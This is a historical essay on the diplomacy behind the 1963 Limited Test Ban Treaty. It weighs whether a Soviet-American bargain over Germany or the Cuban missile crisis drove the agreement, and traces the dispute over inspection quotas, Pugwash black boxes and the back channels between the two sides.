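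American and Soviet diplomats did discuss nuclear weapons and Germany together. A source note in *January–June 1963*, a U.S. State Department collection of diplomatic records, shows that Rusk and Dobrynin discussed the spread of nuclear weapons at a meeting on Berlin that spring. The exchange that best supports Trachtenberg's argument came in August, when Rusk was in Moscow to sign the treaty. Rusk agreed with Khrushchev that Germany was central to relations between their countries and offered to include borders and nuclear weapons in talks on Berlin. He also raised two parts of the supposed bargain, saying that Washington did not want the Germans to get control of nuclear weapons and that American forces in West Germany brought stability.

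Kennedy was also willing to give up the Multilateral Force. In mid-June Bundy advised him to stop pressing the allies to accept it, arguing that few Europeans really wanted the fleet and that pushing it would rule out many of the things Harriman was going to Moscow to discuss. At a meeting on 21 June Kennedy said the plan was "not doing very well anyway", and Bundy suggested keeping it alive as a bargaining chip.

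Officials who favoured the fleet fought back, and Harriman's written instructions described it only as consistent with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But Kennedy told Harriman privately on 10 July that he could hint at dropping the fleet if that seemed useful. Harriman wrote in December 1967 that Kennedy had added it would be "a great relief to get rid of that". The quotation may not be exact, since he wrote it down more than four years later, but a record from July 1963 confirms that Kennedy gave him permission.

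American policy toward France also supports the view that the bargain was about Germany. In the summer of 1963 Kennedy was prepared, if France joined the ban, to give it the data it would otherwise get from atmospheric tests. Rusk told colleagues that Moscow accepted France as a nuclear power. De Gaulle turned the offer down, but the offer and Rusk's remark show that neither superpower was treating every bomb in Western Europe as equally dangerous.

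These records show that both governments wanted West Germany to stay non-nuclear and that Kennedy was ready to trade for something, but they do not show the trade Trachtenberg describes. Kennedy told Harriman that he might use the fleet "in terms of the China problem or otherwise", and early drafts of the instructions had made dropping the fleet conditional on an end to China's nuclear programme. Nobody in Moscow took up the subject, so Kennedy never had to decide whether to drop the fleet.

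### The non-aggression pact

In his speech of 2 July, Khrushchev proposed a non-aggression pact for Europe alongside the test ban. NATO and Warsaw Pact members would promise not to use force to settle disputes with each other. This would have changed little militarily for the West, since its governments already said they would not attack. But if East Germany signed as an equal of West Germany, the pact would imply that Germany's division was permanent. Bonn objected for that reason, and de Gaulle disliked agreements about Europe that others made without him. Kennedy decided not to tie the pact to the test ban.

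On 22 July Gromyko pressed Harriman and the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, to agree on the pact in Moscow. He argued that recognition was a question of form, which they could solve. Harriman answered that the allies would need long negotiations, and raised the danger that East Germany might suddenly close the routes to West Berlin. Gromyko refused to link access to the pact. According to the State Department telegram, he said that doing so "would mean burying" the pact. Hailsham suggested that Moscow give some assurance about access separately, but Gromyko offered none.

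The next day Gromyko gave way. Harriman reported in *Telegram 295 from Moscow, July 23* that the Soviet government would no longer make the test ban depend on the pact. In exchange, Washington and London promised to consult their allies and look for a way forward. Gromyko complained that the test ban would be considerably weaker without the pact, and said it was "not even beginning of disarmament". He added that the pact would have helped with further steps, "above all with respect to German problem".

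That last remark supports Trachtenberg's argument, because it shows that Gromyko was thinking about Germany two days before he initialled the treaty. The rest of the exchange is harder to reconcile with it. The pact was the obvious place to write down a European settlement, and the Soviet Union gave it up in return for a promise of consultations that never produced one. It also refused to say anything about West Berlin, which was supposed to be its main contribution to the bargain. Lahti concludes that Moscow was not prepared to bargain seriously over a broad settlement, although the Western negotiators seemed interested in one.

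### Bonn's signature

West German leaders reacted as if they had lost something. Washington and London had barely consulted them during the talks, and Bonn did not realize at first that the powers expected both German states to sign. Adenauer and Franz Josef Strauss, the former defence minister, fiercely opposed the treaty.

In public the quarrel was mostly about East Germany. Bonn feared that if both German governments signed the treaty, the West would seem to recognise the eastern one. Kennedy replied that countries often signed treaties alongside governments they did not recognise. According to Time's *Cold War*, he cited the agreement on Laos, which both the United States and communist China had signed. The three-capital arrangement allowed East Germany to sign only in Moscow. Bonn still wanted to attach a note saying that signing did not imply recognition. Washington refused because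 it feared unsettling the treaty, but promised to make the point before the Senate.

Internal papers show that some West German officials were also worried about the nuclear question. Their ambassador in Moscow argued against signing because it would calm Soviet fears of a German bomb, which he thought were the only thing that could ever make Moscow agree to reunification. Others answered that Bonn would give up little by signing, since a national or Franco-German bomb was politically and economically out of reach. They also worried that staying out would isolate the country and make its allies suspicious. Both sides understood that other governments would read the signature as a statement about West Germany's nuclear intentions.

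Washington pressed West Germany hard to sign the treaty, and Kennedy told the Germans that a refusal would be a catastrophe. Adenauer told Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defence, that the treaty was a success for Moscow. Kennedy then wrote to Adenauer on 6 August, asking for the trust Adenauer had shown Eisenhower's government and hinting that some Americans thought Germans could not be trusted. Rusk then went to Bonn and assured Adenauer that the treaty did not change the status of any unrecognised government. Adenauer dropped his opposition, Kennedy and Rusk made their statements to the Senate, and West Germany signed in all three capitals on 19 August.

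The episode is good evidence that Bonn's signature mattered to Washington and that Bonn had little power to withhold it. It does not show whether the signature was part of a bargain with Moscow, because Kennedy would have wanted it even without one. A West German refusal would have looked like a plan to build a bomb and might have wrecked the treaty. At the talks, the negotiators barely discussed whether West Germany would join. Lahti thinks this was probably because they all expected it to.

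### Was there a bargain?

No document records a bargain over Germany. Trachtenberg does not claim that one does; he describes an understanding that took shape informally. His argument therefore depends on what each government believed the other had accepted, and the evidence is much better for the American side than for the Soviet side. According to UCLA's *Scanned Documents*, the roughly 11,000 pages he copied for his book came from American, British and French archives. Such papers can show what Kennedy would have accepted, but they show Khrushchev's intentions only through what he and his diplomats told Westerners.

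In talks with Westerners that summer, Soviet leaders did not sound as if they had reached a settlement. They said they supported a free West Berlin but still argued that the Western garrisons had to leave. They stressed the need for a German peace treaty but showed little interest in negotiating one. At the August meetings, the British thought a general settlement was impossible for the time being, and Rusk said that none was urgently needed.

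The survival of the Multilateral Force is an even greater difficulty. If Moscow had accepted the test ban as an assurance about German nuclear weapons, it should have worried less about the fleet afterwards. Instead, it kept trying to stop the fleet. The historian Douglas Selvage, whom Lahti cites, found a Soviet memorandum to Polish leaders about a proposal that Gromyko made to Kennedy in October 1963, two months after Bonn signed the test ban. Moscow would sign a nonproliferation treaty that did not mention the fleet if Washington promised that the fleet would never come about. The Americans rejected the idea.

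Adenauer's government became keener on the Multilateral Force. It saw the lack of consultation over the treaty as a sign that the superpowers might make deals at its expense, and wanted the fleet to tie the Americans to its defence. In December 1963 the foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, told Rusk that West Germany would consider a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only after the fleet existed. President Johnson's government began to abandon the plan in December 1964. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) dates the American-Soviet agreement on nuclear sharing in NATO to 1964–1966. On that timetable, the superpowers settled the German nuclear question three years after the test ban.

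Trachtenberg has a reasonable reply to much of this. Neither government could have put such an understanding in writing. Bonn would have revolted against a text that made its inferior status permanent, and Khrushchev could hardly have signed away his claims on West Berlin while Beijing was accusing him of surrender. The fleet was still only a plan, and the United States meant to keep a veto over its missiles. On this view, the governments' behavior is what counts. After 1963 Moscow did not force another major crisis over Berlin, American troops stayed in West Germany, and the Germans never got control of a nuclear weapon. Trachtenberg still holds to the general point, writing in *The Rules-Based International Order* (2025) that peace came because the West eventually worked out "a fundamental understanding with the Soviet Union".

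But the same behaviour is possible without any bargain if each government was doing what it already preferred. Kennedy wanted West Germany non-nuclear for his own reasons and would have kept it so even if Moscow had offered nothing. American troops stayed largely because West Germans wanted them. In October 1963 Washington promised Adenauer's successor, Ludwig Erhard, that they would remain as long as needed, and reminded him of West Germany's purchases of American arms to offset their cost. Soviet officials said they had been satisfied with the situation in Berlin since the Wall was built.

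The political scientist Robert Jervis, introducing a discussion of Trachtenberg's later essays, has a similar doubt about Trachtenberg's method, which joins scattered actions into one coherent policy even though leaders often improvise and contradict themselves. American policy on the fleet that summer is a fair example. Bundy wanted to ease off, and others in Washington wanted to press ahead. Kennedy left the official position unchanged while telling Harriman that he might bargain it away.

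The test ban was also a weak way to keep a country non-nuclear, since a party could still build a bomb. Israel signed in August 1963 with little hesitation and continued its nuclear programme. American officials did not describe the treaty as a large change in West Germany's status. Bonn fought much harder later in the decade over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did forbid non-nuclear members from acquiring nuclear weapons.

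The historian Vojtech Mastny (2008), by contrast, presents the treaty as a possible missed opportunity for détente in *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*. If he is right, the larger settlement had still not been made when the treaty was signed. Selvage's evidence fits this reading well, because Khrushchev and Kennedy both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and each was more flexible about the fleet than the other knew. Lahti suggests that quarrels within each capital and alliance made both leaders so guarded that they never made their aims clear. Trachtenberg could answer that they missed only a formal agreement and that the informal one held, but it is hard to believe they had an informal agreement when they understood each other so poorly.

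The German explanation is therefore more persuasive about motives than about a deal. The Soviets did fear a West German bomb, and this probably made a treaty that Bonn would have to sign more attractive to them. The fear may also help explain the timing, since the fleet and the Franco-German treaty both became more pressing after August 1962. But Khrushchev signed without getting rid of either, so their removal cannot have been a condition for signing.

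### Where Cuba comes in

The issues in the bargain Trachtenberg describes were older than the missile crisis. Soviet leaders had feared a German bomb since the 1950s, and Germany had been divided for even longer. The crisis could still matter to his account if it ended Soviet pressure on Berlin. Western leaders found it hard to offer concessions over Germany while Khrushchev was threatening the city, because any agreement would have looked like a surrender. After Khrushchev backed down over Cuba, Kennedy could discuss Germany without seeming to give in. In August 1963 both Rusk and Khrushchev thought an understanding was more likely than it had been a few years before.

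The political scientist James Richardson draws the opposite conclusion from the same change. In a 1966 study that Lahti cites, he argues that after the crisis the Americans were more confident and Soviet pressure on Berlin was weaker, so Washington no longer needed a Berlin settlement. This is a problem for Trachtenberg's account, in which the Soviet Union got something in return for leaving the city alone. If Khrushchev had already stopped pressing because he had lost his nerve over Cuba, he had much less to offer.

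Trachtenberg could reply that a Soviet pause after a defeat might not last, and that Kennedy had good reason to make concessions for something more lasting. The Soviet demand for the garrisons to leave, which Moscow repeated in 1963, gives this reply some support. But Rusk's remark that no settlement was urgent suggests the Americans did not feel they had to concede much. The Berlin Wall had also removed one of the main reasons for Soviet pressure more than a year before the crisis, by stopping East Germans from leaving through West Berlin, so the crisis only partly explains why Berlin was quieter in 1963.

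## Whether the crisis broke the deadlock over inspections

Soon after the crisis, in December 1962, Khrushchev offered to let inspectors into the Soviet Union. Kennedy welcomed the offer, and their representatives met ten times in January. The talks then broke down over the number of inspections, which the two governments never settled. If fear of another Cuba made a treaty possible, Kennedy and Khrushchev should have made their best progress that winter, when the fear was fresh. Supporters of the catalyst account have to explain why they didn't. They also have to explain letters from September and early October 1962, which show that part of the winter's bargaining had begun before Kennedy knew about the missiles.

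### The black boxes

The idea of replacing inspectors with sealed instruments reached Khrushchev through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West have met as private individuals since 1957. The tenth conference took place in London in the first week of September 1962. Brennan (1963), in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, estimates that some 200 people came, many of them new to disarmament. Dyson (1962), in *Pugwash 1962*, reports that everyone who attended both meetings found the small one in Cambridge that August more useful.

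In London, three American and three Soviet scientists jointly proposed a large network of automatic seismic stations. An international authority would collect and analyse the records. According to FAS (1962), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, the scientists hoped that an international commission would then need "very few on-site inspections". Accounts differ on whose idea it was. Khrushchev credited two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney. Kennedy's officials described it to him as a Soviet proposal, and British Pugwash credits American and Russian scientists.

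On 28 September Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept such stations if they made an agreement easier. Some would be near the borders of the nuclear powers, and two or three would be inside each power's territory, where earthquakes were most frequent. He offered no inspectors, and called the arrangement "a sort of mechanical control without men". In case the West refused a comprehensive ban on these terms, he renewed Kuznetsov's August offer of a partial ban with a pause in underground tests, which he suggested should last five years.

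Kennedy discussed the letter the next day with Charles Bohlen and Llewellyn Thompson, both former ambassadors to Moscow, and taped the conversation. In the transcript by Naftali and Zelikow, *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, neither adviser recalls Khrushchev proposing the stations before. Bohlen doubted the stations could replace inspectors. Kennedy was more concerned about the five years. His brother had apparently told Dobrynin on 18 September that Washington might accept a six-month pause, and Khrushchev had treated this as agreement in principle.

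Kennedy replied on 8 October in his *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. He wrote that the stations were worth developing, but that his scientists wanted many more than two or three, along with "a modest number of on-site inspections". He rejected the five-year pause, but thought a partial test ban was "within striking distance" and wanted it by 1 January 1963. He and Khrushchev were therefore already negotiating in private eight days before he saw the photographs from Cuba.

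### From machines to inspectors

After the crisis Khrushchev offered to accept inspectors as well as automatic seismic stations. This was a change from his September letter but not a new Soviet position. In 1959 Eisenhower acknowledged in a letter to Khrushchev that the Soviet delegate in Geneva had formally proposed a fixed number of inspections each year. Moscow was willing to accept up to three a year until it withdrew the offer in November 1961.

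The Soviets also renewed the offer earlier than Khrushchev's letter of 19 December suggests. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, described two conversations there with Kuznetsov. In late October 1962 Kuznetsov asked whether the United States could accept two or three detection stations and two or three inspections by invitation. Dean did not give the day, so this may have been shortly before or after Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. On 7 November Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev with the same figures. The day before, the Soviet bloc had still voted in the General Assembly in line with its earlier position.

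Between 28 September and 7 November, Khrushchev went from refusing inspectors to accepting two or three visits a year. Both the crisis and Kennedy's letter of 8 October, which asked for inspections, came in those weeks, and either could have changed his mind. In his December letter, Khrushchev wrote that the end of the crisis had made it possible to "solve a far simpler question", that of nuclear tests. This is the best evidence in this episode for the catalyst account, but he was making an offer and had good reason to recall a recent success that both sides shared.

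Khrushchev's December letter combined the two ideas, offering two or three inspections a year in earthquake areas and naming places for three black boxes. On the same day Joseph Godber, the British minister who had argued with Kuznetsov in August, told Parliament that black boxes could help but would not remove the need for some inspection (Hansard, 1962).

Kennedy replied on 28 December, in a *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the White House released in January. He was encouraged that Khrushchev accepted the principle of inspection, and offered precautions against spying on the way to a site. But he objected to limiting visits to earthquake areas, since a tremor where earthquakes were rare would be especially suspicious. The three sites for the boxes were also outside the most earthquake-prone regions, where the boxes would have been most useful. He pointed out that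 the American scientists at Pugwash had spoken only for themselves and that none was a seismologist. On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the boxes but did not offer more inspections.

### Two to four, or eight to ten

Khrushchev believed he had already met the American terms. He wrote that Dean had told Kuznetsov the United States might accept between two and four inspections a year. Kennedy answered that Dean had mentioned only a number between eight and ten.

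Dean said that he explained the American figure for inspections to Kuznetsov on 7 November. Washington had previously wanted one inspection for every five unexplained tremors. Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 such tremors a year on their territory, which would have meant 12 inspections. Even with 100 or more tremors, the Americans would have asked for at most 20 inspections. Better detection research now allowed a lower figure, closer to eight or ten than to two or three. Kuznetsov replied, "then there can be no agreement."

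If Dean's account is right, Kuznetsov could hardly have misunderstood him. But Dean wrote it more than three months later, to defend himself after Kuznetsov had publicly claimed in Geneva that Dean had accepted three inspections and three stations. Each side had also used the same figures for inspections as for stations. The Soviet side proposed two or three of each, and Dean wanted eight to ten of each. Kuznetsov reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number of inspections. Kuznetsov could have reported that as three if he was eager to bring Moscow good news.

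The other possible source of the confusion was Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner is usually said to have given a hint to Yevgeny Fedorov, a Soviet scientist. But the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Rusk's record of what Norman Cousins told him about a visit to Moscow, names Zhukov, the *Pravda* editor who later spoke to Harriman. Zhukov told Cousins that Wiesner had told him two or three inspections would be enough, and that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy rejected their offer. The claim passed through three people before Rusk wrote it down. The dates are also puzzling, because Cousins visited in mid-December and Kennedy did not answer Khrushchev's letter until the 28th. Zhukov may have meant Dean's refusal in November, or Cousins may have mixed in something he heard later.

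Macmillan thought the misunderstanding was genuine and gave an earlier example. In a conversation in Moscow in 1959, he had casually mentioned figures from twelve down to three, and Khrushchev had treated the remark as a British proposal ever since.

Khrushchev probably misjudged what Kennedy would accept, but he did not get the figure of three inspections from Dean's remarks on 7 November. It was already in the memorandum Kuznetsov brought to that meeting, and it had been the Soviet limit since 1959. The mistake may have helped to produce the December offer. Wittner, in *Looking Back*, writes that Khrushchev persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept inspections because he believed the number would satisfy Washington. If he had known that Kennedy wanted eight, he might not have asked them.

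The table shows each side's figures by date, taken from the letters and from American records of the talks. The three-station and ten-station figures refer to black boxes in the Soviet Union.

| Date | Western figure for inspections a year | Soviet figure for inspections a year | Black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 to November 1961 | 20, later 12 to 20 | Up to 3 | Not yet at issue |
| 28 November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None | Not yet at issue |
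| 28 September 1962 | Left open | None | Moscow offers 2 or 3 |
| 8 October 1962 | "A modest number" | None | Washington wants many more |
| 7 November 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3, by invitation | Moscow offers 2 or 3; Dean has no instructions |
| 19 December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 | Moscow offers 3 |
| 6 February 1963 | 10, though the American negotiator would take 6 | 2 or 3 | Washington wants 10 |
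| March and April 1963 | 7 | 3 | The gap is "fairly narrow" |
| June 1963 | 7, with 5 or 6 in reserve | 3 | Washington wants 7, Moscow offers 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | Still seeking a comprehensive ban | Offer withdrawn | No longer at issue |

### The talks of January 1963

William Foster, the director of the American disarmament agency, met the Soviet diplomats Nikolai Fedorenko and Semyon Tsarapkin in New York and Washington between 14 and 31 January. The British joined after the fourth meeting. The two sides exchanged specific information. Fedorenko handed over a list of 73 permanent Soviet seismic stations, and his government proposed sites for three black boxes in South Carolina, New Mexico and Washington State.

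The negotiators made little progress on inspections. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records Foster's objection to a quota of three inspections a year. He said the Americans would have to save one until late in the year, leaving two for the other months, because the Soviet Union could test without risk once they had used the last. Tsarapkin answered that his government would not let inspectors come eight to ten times a year. At the same meeting Foster announced that the United States would soon carry out an underground test in Nevada, and Fedorenko asked whether the talks were a cover for more testing.

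The older disputes over search areas and inspection teams were also still open. The Americans thought a team might need to search 700 to 800 square kilometres if there were few stations near a tremor, compared with the 200 or 500 they had proposed in 1961. Moscow wanted to agree on the number of inspections first, while Washington wanted to settle the other terms first, because a generous quota would be useless if the inspectors could not do their work. But in *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*, Wiesner complained that the Americans had no clear policy on many of these points.

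Fedorenko ended the private talks on 31 January and said his government would continue negotiating in the larger Geneva committee. According to the Office of the Historian, American officials judged that Moscow still wanted a treaty and that it hoped other delegations would press Washington for better terms.

The scientific case for a large quota was weakening at the same time. On 6 February, according to McCone's notes in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), Foster told John McCone, the director of the CIA, that he expected 40 to 50 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union, and that American intelligence might explain as many as half. The old rule of one inspection for every five tremors would justify eight to ten inspections, or only four or five if intelligence explained half the tremors. Foster thought six would be acceptable. McCone was still unhappy with the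 treaty because he believed it would stop American weapons development without guaranteeing that Soviet development stopped too.

### The letters between Macmillan and Kennedy

By March the Americans had come down to seven inspections a year and the Soviets were offering three. Macmillan found it "almost inconceivable" that they could not close the gap. In his *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16*, he argued that Khrushchev could not reasonably claim that three inspections were safe while four or seven endangered Soviet security. The difference was also not very large for the West. If there were about 25 unexplained tremors a year, inspectors could check 28 percent of them with seven visits, 20 percent with five and 12 percent with three. Macmillan suggested carrying unused visits over to later years and asked Kennedy to consider sending Harriman or Robert Kennedy to Moscow.

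He also wanted an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, which he called "the real key to the German problem". He traced his sense of obligation to the promises he had made Khrushchev in February 1962, when he offered to take part personally if the negotiations reached deadlock. He reviewed the Soviet tests of 1961, his meeting with Kennedy in Bermuda that December and the Geneva talks. He did not mention Cuba, which is surprising in a long appeal for urgency written less than five months after the crisis, though it does not prove that the crisis had no effect on him.

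Kennedy was more cautious. In late March, in his *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, he attributed the stall to Khrushchev's other problems: the quarrel with China, the cost of arms to Soviet consumers and a reorganisation of the bureaucracy. He thought Khrushchev was probably not ready to make another concession to the West and might refuse a sudden new offer. Kennedy was willing to spread the quota over several years but would not meet Khrushchev just to settle the number of inspections. In April, in his *Telegram From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, he recalled the failed Paris summit of 1960 and said he wanted a meeting only if agreement was very likely.

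Their joint letter, which the ambassadors delivered on 24 April, combined the two approaches. Kennedy and Macmillan (1963), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, admitted that the negotiations had reached "an impasse". They suggested a quota covering several years and offered to send senior representatives to Moscow. The first reaction was poor. Kennedy told reporters that he was not "overly sanguine", according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. But on 30 April, according to the notes to Kennedy's April *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Khrushchev accepted a separate suggestion that Kennedy send a personal envoy and proposed dates in June.

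The envoys eventually mattered more than the new quota, because they could negotiate a partial treaty once Khrushchev was ready for one. Macmillan had been pressing for personal intervention since before the crisis. He revived the idea in March because of the deadlock over inspections, not Cuba.

### Norman Cousins and Khrushchev

Cousins, the magazine editor and campaigner against nuclear testing, first went to see Khrushchev on behalf of Pope John XXIII. The Vatican wanted better relations with Moscow but was upset that Soviet propagandists had distorted its statements from the week of the missile crisis. Before Cousins left, Kennedy asked him to tell Khrushchev that the administration wanted peace and saw a test ban as an important step toward it.

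Cousins and Khrushchev met in mid-December 1962. Wittner, relying on Cousins's memoir, reports that they talked for more than three hours and that Khrushchev wanted to move "right away" toward a treaty. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy five days later. Rusk, recording Cousins's report, had the impression that the meeting lasted two hours, and in the published part of his note Zhukov, not Khrushchev, spoke about testing. Zhukov warned that Khrushchev "has to have some results for his policy" of seeking agreements with the West, or Soviet policy would change. By this account, Khrushchev had a political reason for wanting a treaty, in addition to any fear left over from Cuba.

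Cousins also left a vivid account of that fear. He recalled Khrushchev saying that he had asked his military advisers to assure him that standing firm over Cuba would not kill five hundred million people, and that they had looked at him as though he were out of his mind. The story is the recollection of a peace campaigner who liked Khrushchev, and Khrushchev had good reason to present himself to Cousins as more sensible than his advisers.

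Kennedy met Cousins for 80 minutes on 12 March 1963 and asked him to try again. In April Cousins spent six hours with Khrushchev at his country retreat and found him angry about the inspections. By the end Khrushchev had accepted Kennedy's explanation that there had been "an honest misunderstanding", but he did not offer a fourth inspection and told Cousins that Kennedy should make the next move.

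Wittner thinks Cousins played "a critical role" in bringing about the treaty. The historian Allen Pietrobon makes a similar claim in *The Role of Norman Cousins and Track II Diplomacy in the Breakthrough to the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016). Track II diplomacy means unofficial contacts by private citizens. Pietrobon concentrates on Cousins as a go-between, while Wittner also stresses his standing as the leader of a movement that had made testing controversial. In *The improbable triumvirate Khrushchev, Kennedy, and Pope John* (1971), Cousins gave most of the credit for the better mood of 1963 to the three men in his title.

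The documents support a weaker claim about the negotiations than Wittner makes. Kuznetsov had presented the offer of two or three inspections five weeks before Cousins reached Moscow, so Cousins cannot have prompted it. He may have encouraged Khrushchev to repeat it in his own name. In April, Cousins may also have calmed Khrushchev just before the joint letter arrived. But Macmillan had already suggested to Kennedy in March the idea of sending an envoy, and the only direct evidence that Khrushchev's mood changed is Cousins's memoir.

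### The American University speech

Cousins had a clearer influence on what Kennedy said in public. After his return he urged Kennedy to make a speech offering the Russians a new approach, and he repeated the advice in a 30 April message that survives in Sorensen's papers. Kennedy had him discuss the speech with Sorensen, who drew on a draft by Cousins. Schlesinger later wrote that the State Department would never have proposed such a speech on its own initiative.

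In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to the Soviet Union and the Cold War, and said that both sides had "a mutually deep interest" in peace and in halting the arms race. He also promised not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests. He gave up little for the time being by doing so, but he gave Khrushchev something without asking for inspections in return.

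According to the Office of the Historian, Khrushchev told Harriman on 26 July that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. By then the negotiators had initialled the treaty, and both men had reason to be gracious. Wittner calls the speech "the catalyst", but it cannot have persuaded Khrushchev to hold the talks, because he had already agreed to them. It could have influenced the terms he was willing to accept in July.

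The speech did nothing to settle the dispute over inspections. Kennedy said the Moscow talks would aim for a comprehensive ban, for which his government still wanted seven inspections. Around that time, Wiesner told him in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that the two sides had reached "a complete impasse".

Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, proposed a way around the deadlock. About 38 percent of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and 35 percent in Kamchatka, two remote regions with few military secrets. He suggested that Kennedy accept Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and ask for two more that the West could use only in the Kuriles. Wiesner thought this would deter cheating about as well as five ordinary inspections. The idea of black boxes had helped restart the bargaining in September, but by then he would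 have accepted three or none, since they would add little to what Western instruments could already detect.

### Sakharov and Adamsky

Inside the Soviet weapons programme, the physicists Andrei Sakharov and Viktor Adamsky urged officials to accept a partial test ban. Sakharov had worried about fallout since 1957, when he calculated that even a "clean" one-megaton bomb would release enough radioactive carbon to kill 6,600 people over the next 8,000 years. He objected openly in July 1961 when Khrushchev decided to resume testing. In September 1962 he tried and failed to stop a test that he thought had no technical purpose. The American Institute of Physics biography *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* credits him with finally persuading the Soviet leadership to accept an American proposal for a partial test ban. Sakharov wrote that he was "proud of my contribution to the Moscow Treaty".

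Adamsky, who worked at Arzamas-16, the main Soviet weapons laboratory, recalled in *Dear Mr. Krushchev* (1995) how he and his colleagues tried to persuade officials to support a ban on all but underground tests. He said their motive was concern about the medical dangers of fallout rather than fear of war.

Both accounts are recollections, and the date of the scientists' approach is uncertain. AIP places Sakharov's success between his defeat in September 1962 and the treaty. If the scientists made their case before the crisis, Khrushchev heard it and still insisted on a pause in underground tests in his letter of 28 September. If they made it afterwards, the crisis may have made officials more willing to listen. The accounts do not establish what Khrushchev thought of the argument, but they do show that some Soviet insiders favoured a partial ban for reasons unconnected with Cuba.

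### Which channels the crisis opened

The table sorts the contacts described above by whether they existed before the crisis, and by the kind of evidence for them.

| Channel | First known use on the test ban | Relation to the crisis | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macmillan and Kennedy's letters to Khrushchev | February 1962 | Existed before; used again in April 1963 | Letters |
| Khrushchev and Kennedy's private letters | By September 1962 | Existed before; used again in December | Letters |
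| Pugwash scientists | September 1962, for the black boxes | Existed before | Joint statement; Khrushchev's letter |
| Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin | 18 September 1962 | Existed before | White House tape |
| Dean and Kuznetsov | August 1962, in Geneva | Existed before; used again in New York | Conference record; Dean's later letter |
| Norman Cousins | December 1962 | Opened afterwards, partly because of it | Rusk's note; Cousins's memoir |
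| Foster, Fedorenko and Tsarapkin | January 1963 | Opened afterwards, through the December letters | American records |
| Envoys to Moscow | Proposed in spring 1963 | Opened afterwards, because of the deadlock | Letters |
| Sakharov and Adamsky | Uncertain | Uncertain; Sakharov's opposition to testing was older | Memoirs |

Most of the channels were older than the crisis, and only Cousins's mission began even partly as a direct result of it. Defenders of the catalyst account can answer that the crisis may have made the leaders use the old channels with more determination. Khrushchev's return to inspections and his remark about Cuba in December support this answer. Defenders can also blame the stall on an accident, a misreported conversation in New York that had nothing to do with how much either leader wanted a treaty.

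That defence is only partly convincing, because the mistake explains Khrushchev's anger but not what happened after Kennedy corrected it. From January onward each side knew the other's figures. The Americans lowered their demand by one to three inspections, which Dean had justified by better detection methods, but the Soviets did not raise their offer. Kennedy had to consider a Senate that already doubted a comprehensive ban, and Khrushchev may have been unable to get his colleagues to accept more than three inspections. Cuba did not frighten either leader enough to take those political risks to close a gap of four inspections a year. The Office of the Historian records that when the Moscow talks opened on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered in December.

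## Why Khrushchev accepted in July 1963 what he had refused in August 1962

When Khrushchev received Harriman and Hailsham on 15 July 1963, he withdrew his offer of two or three inspections a year, which put a comprehensive test ban out of reach. But he agreed to a partial ban without requiring a pause in underground tests, a condition his government had attached to every earlier version. The Western draft was still the one Kuznetsov had turned down in August 1962, so Khrushchev's acceptance has to be explained by something else that changed in the eleven months between.

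### When the position changed

By 10 June Khrushchev had agreed to hold talks, but Kennedy announced them as talks about a comprehensive ban. Three days later American officials met to prepare for Moscow. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, a short history of those weeks signed only "W.Y.S.", Harriman was not hopeful. He said that if they expected a refusal, they should either stay at home or treat the trip as a propaganda exercise. Llewellyn Thompson, the former ambassador to Moscow, brought up the partial ban, which he and Rusk had evidently already discussed with Dobrynin.

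Kuznetsov had complained in Geneva that a partial ban would let the Americans go on improving the smaller weapons in which they led. Thompson and Rusk admitted this lead to Dobrynin, but said the Soviet Union could catch up under a ban on atmospheric tests, presumably by testing underground. They said such a ban would also help keep other countries from getting the bomb.

The Americans may have offered Khrushchev restraint in testing as well as an argument. The memorandum describes a possible "tacit understanding" that the United States would hold back its underground tests unless it decided that the Soviet Union was overdoing its own. According to one record, Thompson had already told the Soviets this, but according to another, he only had the option of telling them. If he did tell them, Khrushchev had a private version of the pause he had been demanding, and his reversal was smaller than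 it looked. But the memorandum was written two months later from conflicting papers, and Khrushchev did not mention any such understanding on 15 July.

Khrushchev announced in East Berlin on 2 July that his government was now willing to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, since the Western powers "obstruct the conclusion of an agreement banning all nuclear tests". He did not ask for a pause in underground tests, and he linked the offer only vaguely to a non-aggression pact.

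The memorandum also gives the wrong date for a conversation in which, it says, Khrushchev hinted at a partial ban to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak. It puts the conversation on about 14 June, the day the Chinese party sent its open letter, which would mean that the letter could hardly have influenced him. The CIA's *Spaak's 8 July Conversation with Khrushchev* (1963) places the talk nearly a week after the East Berlin speech and the previous one in September 1961, and the Press's *Spaak in Kiev* (1963) reported Spaak's visit as it began. The author may have confused Spaak with Harold Wilson, the leader of the British Labour Party. *Chruschtschows Westpolitik 1955 bis 1964* (Wettig, 2016), a German edition of Soviet records, lists meetings between Khrushchev and Wilson on 10 and 14 June.

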